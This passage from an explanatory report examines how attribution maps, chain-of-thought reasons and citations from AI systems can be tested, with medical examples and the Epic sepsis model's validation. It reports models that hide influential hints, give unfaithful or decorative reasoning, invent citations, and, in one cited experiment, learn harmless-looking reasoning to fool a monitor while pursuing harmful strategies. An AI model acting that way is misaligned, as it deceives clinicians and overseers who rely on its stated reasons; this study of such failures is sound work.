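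Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the interventional version is the right way to drop an input. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes difficulties with both the interventional and conditional versions. The conditional version can assign importance to an input that has no effect on the model, though some researchers want this. If a lender's model ignores ethnicity but uses postcodes that reveal it, an investigator may want ethnicity to be assigned some importance. The interventional version has to run the model on combinations that never occur, such as insulin without diabetes, and a learned model's output for these may be arbitrary.

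According to *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), the right version depends on the use. A doctor who wants to know what produced the number in front of her needs the interventional version. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, also recommends it as the default for tree models on tabular data.

### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (2016) describes a way to draw heat maps for convolutional neural networks, which detect patterns by passing small filters over an image. The last convolutional layer holds many small grids, each recording where in the image some pattern occurs. To explain a pneumonia score, the software takes four steps:

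1. For every cell in every grid, it calculates the gradient, which is how fast the pneumonia score would rise if the value in that cell rose slightly.
2. It averages the gradients within each grid, and this average becomes the grid's weight.
3. It multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the grids together and sets negative values to zero.
4. It stretches the result to the size of the X-ray and colours it.

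The map is coarse. If the grids have seven cells on each side and the X-ray shows an area 35 cm wide, each cell covers about 5 cm, so a warm patch over a small nodule also covers the ribs around it. The averaging in the second step also gives every cell in a grid the same weight, so the map can highlight a place where a pattern occurs even if that place hardly affected the score. HiResCAM, a later variant, multiplies each cell by its own gradient instead.

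### Scrambling the model

If a heat map describes what a model has learned, it should change when the model loses what it learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer, and drew the maps again. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised the training images but did no better than chance on new ones, so their maps should also have differed from those of properly trained networks.

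Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, failed. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM, also failed. The maps from these two methods stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. They also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any trained model. Such a map looks convincing on an X-ray because it follows the ribs and the heart, but it would follow them whatever the model had learned.

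Whoever runs this test has to compare the maps numerically as well as by eye, because visual comparison alone is unreliable. Integrated Gradients, for example, adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. After randomisation, its maps still showed the shape of the bird in one test photograph. But the correlation between the old and new maps, counting positive and negative values separately, fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

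*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that these results depend on the task and the images. On purpose-built tasks, in which each picture contained several objects but only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed the test as well as plain gradients did. A hospital therefore can't rely on the 2018 results to know whether a method works, and has to run the test on its own model and images.

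A map that fails the test doesn't depend on the model's weights, so it can't show what the model learned. Passing is much weaker evidence that a map describes the model. A program that highlighted the parts of the X-ray the model used *least* would also pass, since those parts change with the weights too.

### Deleting inputs and measuring the change

The engineer who checked Mrs Hall's record ran a deletion test and found that the reasons on her panel had almost no effect on the estimate. For a heat map, the test removes the hottest regions first and records how fast the score drops. If the map describes the model, the score should drop faster than when the same number of regions are removed at random. An insertion test works in reverse, starting from a blurred image and restoring the hottest regions first.

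To remove part of an X-ray, the tester has to replace it with something else, such as a black square, a grey square or a blurred copy of the same region. A model that has never seen a black square in a lung may change its score because of the square, and the tester then learns little about the tissue underneath. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of attribution methods in deletion and insertion tests is highly sensitive to this choice. A supplier that reports a good deletion score with only one kind of replacement may have picked the one that suits its method.

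One remedy, called ROAR, is to remove the supposedly important inputs from all the data, train a new model, and see how much accuracy it loses. Because the new model is trained on data with these gaps, they are no longer unfamiliar to it. Sarpong and Commey consider this one of the more defensible tests, though it takes a lot of computation. However, it can mislead someone who wants to check one particular model. In the diabetes example, an attribution that gives all the credit to x1 is perfectly faithful, but it fails the test because a new model trained without x1 will use x2 and lose no accuracy.

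Different deletion measures can also contradict each other about the same explanation. Suppose a model starts from a risk of 10%. It adds 40 percentage points if the ward or the laboratory has entered a high lactate, and still only 40 if both have. It adds another 30 for fast breathing, so a patient with all three entries gets 80%. One explanation names the ward's lactate entry as the main reason, and another names fast breathing.

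| Reason named | Estimate if only this entry is abnormal | Estimate if only this entry is made normal |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate, ward entry | 50% | 80% |
| Fast breathing | 40% | 50% |

Lactate scores higher on sufficiency, which measures how much of the output remains when only the named reason is present. Fast breathing scores higher on comprehensiveness, which measures how much the output falls when the named reason is removed, because removing the ward's lactate entry leaves the laboratory's in place. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that these two measures can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. They prove the same for either measure paired with infidelity, the average squared error in using the attributions to predict the effect of changing the inputs.

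For this patient, with normal values as the reference, SHAP splits the 40 points for lactate between its two entries, 20 each, and gives fast breathing 30. The panel would list breathing as the top reason, although lactate contributed more. The arithmetic is right, and treating both entries as one input before calculating the attributions fixes the ranking.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a shared requirement but not a sufficient one, and that whoever chooses a measure has to justify it by the claim the explanation is used to make in its setting. Their case study is the notice in which American lenders must state their principal reasons for refusing credit. They examine a bank's proposed procedure for picking those reasons and find that the setting justifies some of the choices in the procedure but does not settle others.

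In a hospital, the doctor's question often determines which inputs the tester should remove. To find out whether the alarm would have gone off without the fast breathing, the tester should remove the fast breathing. To find out whether the lactate alone would have set it off, the tester should remove everything else. A supplier that reports only that its explanations are "92% faithful" hasn't said which of these it tested.

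### Planting a known cause

Nobody knows the correct attribution for a complex model in ordinary use, so testers cannot check the results of deletion tests against it. They can instead build a model whose reasons they know. For example, they might add a small mark to the corner of every training X-ray that shows pneumonia and train a copy of the model on the altered training set. They then add the mark to healthy X-rays to confirm that the model's pneumonia score rises. If it does, a faithful heat map for those X-rays should highlight the corner.

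Sarpong and Commey describe a version of this test for text by Bastings and colleagues, who inserted words that gave away the label into the training data, confirmed that the model used them, and checked whether attributions ranked them near the top. The multi-object pictures in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* allow the same kind of check, because the tester knows which object decides the label.

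Of these tests, only this one has a known right answer, so the tester can calculate an error rate. If the heat map's hottest point falls on the mark in 850 of 1,000 X-rays, the method missed the cause in 15% of them. The tester should also show the marked X-rays to a model that never learned to use the mark. If the method still highlights the corner with the mark, it is reacting to a bright object regardless of whether the model uses it.

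A method that finds a small, sharp mark that is always in the same corner could still miss the much vaguer clues that real X-ray models can use to tell which hospital or machine an image came from. The planted cause should therefore resemble the faults people fear. For Mrs Hall's model, that would mean planting a link between the hour of a test and the outcome.

### Comparing one method with another

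Many data scientists check an explanation by producing a second one with a different method. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 of them. Of these, 22 nearly always used several methods for the same output, and 21 had often seen them disagree. They were concerned when the methods named different top inputs, ranked them differently, or disagreed on whether an input had raised or lowered the output. One recalled a refused loan where one explanation showed bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another showed it counting against. They didn't mind differences in the numbers alone, since a LIME coefficient and a SHAP value measure different things.

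Krishna and colleagues then ran six attribution methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset with seven inputs for each criminal defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings of the inputs for multiple defendants. Disagreement was worse for news articles, where each word is an input. In most comparisons, fewer than one in ten of the top words had the same rank in both explanations. For images, LIME and KernelSHAP, which worked on patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which worked on single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

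When the researchers asked practitioners how they resolved such conflicts, 86% of the answers amounted to either a rule of thumb, such as using a favourite method, or not knowing.

Disagreement between two methods proves that an explanation is wrong only if both are meant to measure the same thing. The conditional and interventional versions of SHAP disagree about insulin, but both are correct because they measure different things. Sarpong and Commey suggest first checking that the methods explain the same output, use the same inputs, fill gaps in the same way and use enough samples. Any disagreement that remains is worth investigating.

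Agreement between two attribution methods is also weak evidence that they describe the model correctly. LIME and KernelSHAP both run the model on altered records, so they can make the same mistake for the same reason. If a hospital shows staff only the explanations on which two methods agree, it filters out some unstable results, but it still hasn't tested the explanations it shows against the model.

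### Comparing heat maps with radiologists' markings

In medical imaging, a popular test is to ask radiologists to mark the diseased region and then measure how much the heat map overlaps with it. A common score is the area that both cover divided by the area that at least one covers. If the radiologist marks 100 square centimetres, the heat map highlights 80 and the two overlap on 60, the score is 60/120, or 0.5.

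*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) tested how well seven saliency methods locate disease. Grad-CAM generally did better than the others, but all seven did significantly worse than a human benchmark. The gap between Grad-CAM and the benchmark was largest for abnormalities that were small or had complex shapes.

Comparing a heat map with the area a radiologist has marked as diseased helps show whether staff could use the map to find disease. It doesn't test whether the map is faithful to the model, because the model may have used another part of the image. Suppose a model recognises pneumonia by a label that one hospital prints on its X-rays. A faithful map would highlight the label and score zero because the label is outside the marked area, while an unfaithful map that highlights the lungs on every X-ray could score well and hide the model's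 reliance on the label.

A low score can therefore mean either that the map misdescribes a model that used the right part of the image, or that it correctly describes a model that used the wrong part. Only an experiment on the model, such as covering the label, can show which is true. A supplier that chooses its heat-map method by overlap with radiologists' markings favours plausibility, and may end up with the method that best hides the model's faults.

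### A model built to receive innocent explanations

The cases so far have assumed that the model's developer does not want to deceive. A developer who does can hide discrimination from explanation methods, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. They built models that classified people by race or sex alone, yet both methods produced harmless-looking explanations. LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial records, which look different from real ones. A model can therefore be built to discriminate against real people but not on the records used to explain it.

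On COMPAS, the first version of the disguised model made the same decision as the openly racist one for every defendant in the test data, but LIME ranked an irrelevant input as the top reason every time. SHAP was harder to fool, but in the corresponding test it ranked something other than race first for 84% of defendants. Models designed to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so using a second method can sometimes expose the deception.

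The models still discriminated on real records, and simply sorting their decisions by race would have revealed this at once, without an explanation. A regulator who suspects discrimination should start with a model's outputs for real people, and should not accept a harmless-looking list of reasons as proof that the model does not discriminate.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

SHAP can also fail on models that were not designed to mislead. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in *PNAS* in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove a limit for every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output for the reference cases. It is linear if, for any model that just adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the attribution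 it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions.

Suppose a model estimates risk from temperature alone. For a patient whose temperature is 35°C, it estimates a 20% risk, and the average risk is 8%, so completeness fixes the attribution for temperature at +12 points. A nurse wants to know whether warming him to 36°C would lower the estimate. The attribution doesn't show this, because it only compares his estimate with the average. It would be +12 both for a model whose estimate falls steadily from 35°C to 37°C and for one whose estimate rises until 36°C and then falls.

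The theorem generalises this to rules that use attributions to decide which of two behaviours a model has near a given case, such as rising or falling with an input. A rule's sensitivity and specificity are the rates at which it identifies each behaviour correctly, measured on the model of each kind for which it does worst. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, a total of 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule based on a complete and linear attribution method can exceed that total.

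The proof assumes that the input can vary around the patient's value and that the reference cases include some values outside the range in question. It also assumes that the family of possible models is flexible enough to behave one way near the patient's value and quite differently further away, as neural networks of ordinary size can.

This result concerns the worst case and doesn't show that SHAP misleads people about most of the models they use, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and examined 20 cases per network. For two tasks, finding the direction in which to change an input and finding inputs that hardly matter, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance on almost all the datasets. Simple gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but on images no method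 did clearly better than chance.

More recent evidence also suggests that the sign of an attribution may be unreliable. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP values for 116 internal features of a language model with the effect of altering those features directly. The size of a SHAP value moderately predicted the size of the effect (correlation 0.26 in the simpler of two set-ups), but its sign did not predict the direction (−0.05). The figures may not carry over to hospital records, which are a different kind of data, but readers rely on the sign when a panel colours inputs red for "raises risk" and blue for "lowers risk".

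Some reliable methods remain despite the theorem. If the model is linear, the usual attribution methods recover its behaviour correctly, and gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes. Anyone with access to the model can also skip the attribution and run the model on changed inputs. Answering the nurse's question takes one extra run, with 36°C in place of 35°C. Harder questions take more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 would detect, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, whether small changes to ten inputs noticeably affect the output, provided the output can't change too abruptly. That is too slow for a doctor at the bedside, but a supplier can easily do it before the sale.

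A second theorem concerns retraining a model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, proves that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once ("complete" here means ranking all the inputs, not adding up). In the diabetes example, a retrained model might use x2 in place of x1 and give every real patient the same output as before. A faithful ranking would then have to change while a stable one would have to stay the same, so the only way to satisfy both is to rank the two inputs as tied. Staff could therefore see the listed reasons change after an update that changed no patient's estimate.

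### A protocol for hospitals and agencies

No single one of these tests is enough, but together they cover much of what can go wrong. Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item checklist for researchers, which includes the output explained, the reference values, a randomisation check and a measure of faithfulness. A buyer needs something shorter that applies to the exact model and software its staff will use. Before showing attributions or heat maps to them, a hospital or agency could demand the following from the supplier, with pass marks agreed in advance:

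1. State in one sentence what staff may conclude from the explanation. Say which output it explains, how the software fills in removed inputs, and which duplicate or closely related inputs it treats as one.
2. Randomise the model's weights and produce the explanations again. If they stay much the same by a numerical comparison, reject the method.
3. Take a few hundred recent local cases, including some where the output was wrong. Change the inputs or regions that the explanation ranks highest, using realistic values, and compare the effect with that of changing others at random. Repeat this with a different kind of replacement. If the display shows directions, check those as well.
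4. Plant a cause that resembles a plausible fault in a copy of the training data, confirm that the retrained model uses it, and report how often the explanation finds it. Report also how often the explanation points to it when the model doesn't use it.
5. Run the explanation several times on the same cases, and on a retrained model of equal accuracy. Tell staff which reasons tend to change places.
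6. Test for discrimination and for errors in particular groups on the model's outputs for real people, never on the explanations alone.

The supplier may report overlap with experts' markings, but only as evidence that the display helps people locate something. If an explanation fails the second or third step, staff should see the output without it. An explanation that passes both still needs a trial in which users receive some deliberately wrong advice, because a faithful explanation can persuade people to accept a wrong output. The supplier should repeat the first five steps after every update to the model or the explanation software, and the sixth after every update to the model.

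## Can the written reasons and citations of language models be checked?

A language model gives its reasons in sentences, which need different tests from attributions. It produces text one short piece at a time, calculating which piece is likely to come next given the question and everything it has written so far. It writes its reasons the same way. Unlike MYCIN, it has no record of its steps to translate into an explanation.

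Many models write a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. Unlike reasons written after the answer, these steps can influence it, because the model calculates the answer partly from them. But a chain of thought can still leave out what decided the answer, since most of the calculation never appears as text.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which researchers traced the calculation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, which is a correct way to do the sum but leaves out the lookup table.

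An inaccurate reason can do harm even when the answer is right. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) warns that such a reason may encourage unsafe generalisations to new cases. If a model's stated reason is a heart trace but its answer actually depended on the patient's age, a doctor may trust the model with the next unusual heart trace.

Readers find such reasons hard to discount because the writing is equally fluent whether the advice is right or wrong. A colleague who is guessing may hesitate, which warns the listener. In the Wuhan experiment, written reasons moved medical students about as far towards wrong advice as towards right advice. Some researchers also treat a model's chain of thought as an account of its computation. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chains of thought, and 217 were classified as doing this. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 were.

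### Changing a detail that should not matter

Ms Rowe is 46 and has a painful left calf, three centimetres bigger around than the right. She took an eleven-hour flight four days ago and played tennis the day after. An out-of-hours clinic gave her one dose of a blood thinner last night in case she had a clot. Her doctor asks a language model whether to scan the leg today or treat her for a muscle strain. The model recommends a scan, mainly because of the flight.

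To check this reason, a tester changes "privately insured" to "publicly insured" in the patient's record and nothing else. The same model can answer the same question differently, so the tester runs each version 20 times. The model recommends a scan 19 times for the private patient and 11 times for the public one, a gap that chance would rarely produce. The answers that advise against a scan give the tennis as the reason, and none of the answers mention insurance. The tennis may have influenced the advice, but it was in both versions, so it can't explain the difference.

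In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues used the order of answer options as the irrelevant detail. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team arranged the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong. Their explanations gave detailed reasons for the wrong answers and never mentioned the order. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

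Newer models seem to resist this bias, at least on medical exam questions. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro three example questions whose answer was always B, followed by questions where B was wrong. The models chose B only 1% to 2% of the time.

Other irrelevant details can still affect a model's decisions. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested two related models, one with extra training in reasoning, on loan applications. In each model, it found three biases that very rarely appeared in the written reasons. The model with the extra training favoured female applicants and the other did not, so the training changed the biases without reducing their number.

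A tester can also change a detail that might matter and see whether the reasons reflect the change. If Ms Rowe's pain began four years ago instead of four days ago, the model's reasons shouldn't still describe a recent swelling. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) made such changes to medical exam questions, such as swapping the patient's sex or replacing "acute" with "chronic". Across the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, 72.9% of the changes affected neither the reasoning nor the answer. When they changed a question about acute mountain sickness to chronic mountain sickness, Llama-3.1-8B's reasoning was still about the acute form.

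The 72.9% doesn't mean that the models were at fault that often. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the altered questions and found that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them. A good doctor might also give the same answer without mentioning a change that didn't affect it. But Llama's reasoning about the wrong illness was an error. Corrupting the written reasoning left accuracy about the same, which suggests that the models hardly used it. Most of the models were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

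### Adding a hint

The tester now restores Ms Rowe's record and adds a sentence to the question: "A colleague thinks this is a muscle strain." The model's advice changes from a scan to rest, and the written reason is that tennis often strains the calf. Giving weight to a colleague's opinion may be reasonable, but the written reason doesn't mention the colleague. The doctor therefore thinks the two opinions were reached independently, when the second is largely a copy of the first.

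Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used hints of this kind in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they put six types of hint into multiple-choice questions, including an expert's supposed opinion, an answer in the question's metadata, and an answer key supposedly obtained without permission. They then checked how often a model acknowledged a hint that had influenced its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so users can't take length as a sign of honesty.

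Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and hints towards wrong answers. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, and the rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. They acknowledged a leaked answer key 79% of the time, but an expert's opinion only 54% of the time and their own supposed earlier answer 36% of the time. Of these hints, the expert's opinion is most like the colleague's opinion about Ms Rowe.

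These rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of cases in Young's test, nearly twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, that the provider may have updated the model, and that the judge, another language model, accepted more kinds of acknowledgement. A second way of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave an overall rate of 82.6% instead of 69.7%. A supplier that claims its model's reasons are "75% faithful" should therefore publish the hints and the judge's instructions.

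The rates also cover reasoning that a doctor may never see. Many models write a long "thinking" text and then a shorter answer for the user. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young took 10,506 cases where the model had followed the hint and searched both texts for words related to it.

| Where the hint appears | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking text and answer | 32.4% |
| Thinking text only | 55.4% |
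| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have found no mention of the hint in about two thirds of the cases. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its thinking texts and in none of its 819 answers. A word search is a crude measure because it misses paraphrases and counts words such as "expert" even when they are unrelated to the hint. Still, the gap is large enough that a hospital should find out whether its supplier tested the thinking texts or the answers.

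Afolabi and colleagues tried the hint check on more widely used models, adding a sentence such as "The correct answer is option B" to 100 medical exam questions when B was wrong. GPT-5 gave the hinted answer 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, while the other two almost never did. The models may have treated such a blunt hint as an instruction. Newer models have also since replaced all three. But a doctor who types her own suspicion into the question gives a similar hint, and may then read the reply as confirmation.

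Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving out a hint doesn't prove that a reason is unfaithful, since any short explanation omits some of what influenced the answer. They found that many of the supposedly unfaithful chains counted as faithful under other tests, more than half for some models. Models also mentioned hints much more often when they could reason at greater length, up to 90% of the time in some settings. A hint could also influence the answer through the written reasoning without appearing in it, for example by changing which arguments the model wrote down.

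This is a good objection to treating the hint check as a complete measure of faithfulness. But Ms Rowe's doctor still needs to know that the advice came partly from her colleague. An explanation that omits the deciding influence doesn't meet that need, whether researchers call it unfaithful or merely incomplete.

Developers also can't solve the problem just by rewarding models for good-looking reasons. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which models' rewards depended partly on a monitor that read their reasoning. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still pursuing harmful strategies. A tester should therefore use some hints that the developer has not seen.

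### Removing the fact that the reason cites

The model's written explanation gave Ms Rowe's flight as the main reason for recommending the scan. The tester deletes the flight from her original record and runs the model another 20 times. If it recommends a scan in only five of these runs, the flight clearly mattered. If it still recommends a scan in 19 of them, as before, the flight wasn't necessary for the advice.

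That second result wouldn't prove that the reason was false, because her swollen calf might justify a scan even without the flight. Deletion tests on attributions have the same problem, as with the patient whose high lactate appeared in two entries. The tester can also remove the flight and the swelling together. If the model still recommends a scan for a sore calf after tennis, its stated reasons had little influence on its advice.

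Afolabi and colleagues asked the three models for up to five reasoning steps per question, each with the exact words from the question that supported it. They then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time. Exam questions usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so the figure would probably be low even for a model that uses them all. The researchers call their result a lower bound because they never removed several clues together.

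They also conclude that removing the quotations helped more often than it harmed, but average accuracy fell slightly for all three models, so the removals did more harm than good overall. They compared the share of right answers that a removal spoiled with the share of wrong answers that it repaired. For GPT-5 the second share was 28 percentage points higher, but the model had answered only eight of the 100 questions wrongly, so there were few repairs.

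All of these medical tests used multiple-choice questions. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls the faithfulness of reasoning the clearest gap in clinical evaluation and proposes extending the removal test to diagnoses that models write in their own words. A law firm also can't learn from these medical tests how often its system gives false reasons for legal advice.

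*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) applies the test to the more practical task of matching patients to clinical trials. When a system rejects a patient and names an obstacle, the researchers remove it from the record and see whether the verdict changes. They also asked a language model to list the unmet requirements that would make the patient eligible if met, but the list did not reliably predict the model's later verdicts. If a doctor asks the model "Would you still scan her if she hadn't flown?", the answer may therefore not match what the model would decide without the flight. The doctor would do better to delete the flight and ask the original question again in a new conversation.

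### Does the source exist, support the sentence and fit the patient?

A citation points to something outside the model, so a reader can check it without knowing how the model works. The model's advice about Ms Rowe ends with a cited claim: "If no scan is available, a normal D-dimer blood test rules out a clot." Her doctor looks up the reference and finds a real paper, but it only partly supports the claim. In the study, a normal result ruled out a clot in patients whom doctors had already judged to be at low risk, a condition the model left out. The study also excluded anyone who had taken a blood thinner, which can lower the test result. Ms Rowe had a dose last night, so the study doesn't cover her case.

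*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates these three questions and notes that a list of sources often answers only the first. The SourceCheckup study by Wu and colleagues (2025) examined the second by comparing medical statements from language models with the sources they cited. It found that a valid link did not guarantee that the source fully supported the answer, including in systems that use retrieval, which search for documents first and write the answer from what they find. Retrieval makes it easier to cite real documents, but the model can still drop a condition or overstate a result when it summarises them.

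*Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026) checked citations in answers to real clinical questions and asked whether physicians were more satisfied when the citations were better. Five physicians at an Israeli hospital each supplied ten difficult questions about their patients. They put the first five to GPT-4o, o1 and OpenEvidence (a system built for healthcare) themselves, which produced 75 answers. For the other five, they received 100 answers without knowing the source: 75 from the same three systems and 25 written by researchers without AI. They rated each answer from 1 to 5 on points such as reliability, clarity and relevance.

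The three systems cited 1,344 sources in 150 answers, and 78% of the sources existed. About 65% of o1's citations were invented, which accounts for nearly all the nonexistent sources, while none of OpenEvidence's were. Of the sources that existed, 88% were relevant to the question. The physicians' median rating was 4 out of 5, both when they used the systems themselves and when they did not know who had written the answer.

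Satisfaction with the systems' answers correlated only weakly and inconsistently with the quality of the citations, including their relevance. The human answers, whose sources all existed, scored somewhat higher for reliability, new information and clarity, but not significantly higher overall. A hospital therefore can't use doctors' satisfaction as evidence that a system's citations are sound.

Ben Shitrit and colleagues suggest automation bias as an explanation, but a simpler possibility is that the physicians may have been able to spot a false citation and never looked. They rated whole answers, including their length and whether they saved time, and the questionnaire didn't ask them to verify the references. The study also didn't assess whether the answers were medically correct, so an answer with invented references may still have given good advice. The sample was small, with five physicians,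 and some of the researchers worked for the study's sponsor, although someone who took no part in collecting the data did the analysis.

Invented references are the easiest fault to catch because a computer can look each one up in a database. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes that they are particularly harmful to patients, who may take them as a sign of reliability and be misled when they try to verify the advice. Checking whether a source supports a sentence takes more work. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* proposes that software split an answer into single claims and check each separately.

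If the checker is itself a language model, someone has to test it too. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that four models gave sources with impossible statistics almost the same weight as sources with valid ones, whether or not the models reasoned first. A checker with this weakness could approve a sentence because it matches the source, even if the source's statistics are impossible. A hospital could test the checker on 100 sentences with real citations, after altering half of the sentences so that their sources no longer support them, and count how many of the altered sentences it catches.

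Whether a source fits the patient depends on facts that may not be in the question. If Ms Rowe's doctor hadn't typed in the dose of blood thinner, no software could have detected the problem from the text alone. The doctor will often still have to do this part of the check.

### A claim the doctor can check

A doctor deciding how to treat one patient may find a claim she can check more useful than a faithful account of the model's reasoning that she can't. Suppose a model recommends a scan for Ms Rowe because her record resembles thousands of others in which a scan followed. An explanation giving this reason would be faithful, but the doctor would have nothing to examine. If the explanation instead cites Ms Rowe's swollen calf and a guideline on suspected clots, the doctor can measure the leg and read the guideline. The swelling and the guideline may justify the scan even if the model arrived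 at its recommendation in some other way.

Such claims can still mislead the doctor if the model selects them to fit its advice. It could cite a real paper on tennis injuries to support rest, and write only accurate sentences, but leave out the swelling. She should first look for the claim that decides between a scan and rest, and then for any fact in the record that supports the other option.

Checking the guideline also helps the doctor judge only this piece of advice. She can't learn from it whether the model gives different advice for publicly insured patients or tends to repeat whatever a colleague has suggested. The supplier or the hospital has to test for that by changing details in the records and running the model many times, preferably before any doctor uses it.

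## How do opacity, weak validation and unjustified trust reinforce one another?

A hospital that can't verify a system's advice or its stated reasons may still trust the system, because somebody has tested it or because many other hospitals use it. Both grounds can be weak, and one explanation for how bad systems stay in use is that the weaknesses feed each other:

1. Outsiders cannot inspect the system, so they rely on the developer's own test.
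2. The test does not match the patients, records or definitions at the place of use.
3. Users see too few outcomes to discover the mismatch.
4. The system stays in use, and people take its wide use as evidence of quality, so nobody demands a better test.

Each step is plausible, but showing that opacity causes weak validation and unjustified trust requires evidence, because a system may be accurate or inaccurate whether it is secret or open. The best-documented case is a sepsis alarm in American hospitals.

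### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells health record software to 56% of US hospitals and health systems, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. In 2018 it released a model that gives each hospital patient a sepsis score and updates it every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and put its AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. AUC is the probability that the model scores a patient with sepsis above one without it, so random scoring would get 0.5. The model was proprietary, and outsiders could not read its formula.

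*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The AUC was 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, and the model missed 1,709 of these at an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended. It raised an alert in 6,971 hospitalisations. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

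| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model detected 843 sepsis cases, a third of the total, and about 12% of its 6,971 alerts were correct. Staff would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

The average risk of sepsis across all hospitalisations was 6.6%. The risk was 12.1% when there was an alert and 5.4% when there wasn't, so the absence of an alert was almost no reassurance.

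Doctors had also spotted many of the 843 cases themselves. Only 183 of the patients the model identified had not received antibiotics in time, so there were 38 alerts for each patient who might have benefited. Epic defended the model by citing the same 183 patients, whom staff might otherwise have missed. Whether the alerts are worthwhile depends on how long it takes to examine 38 patients and what else the staff would have done with the time.

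Jercich reports two further replies from Epic. The company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, and that each hospital has to tune the threshold for its own staff. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but the model already missed two thirds of the cases and would have missed even more. The threshold also can't explain the low AUC, because the AUC measures how well the scores rank patients across all thresholds. Epic also said its customers had "complete transparency" into the model, but even if they did, researchers and patients elsewhere did not.

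### Why Epic's own figure was higher

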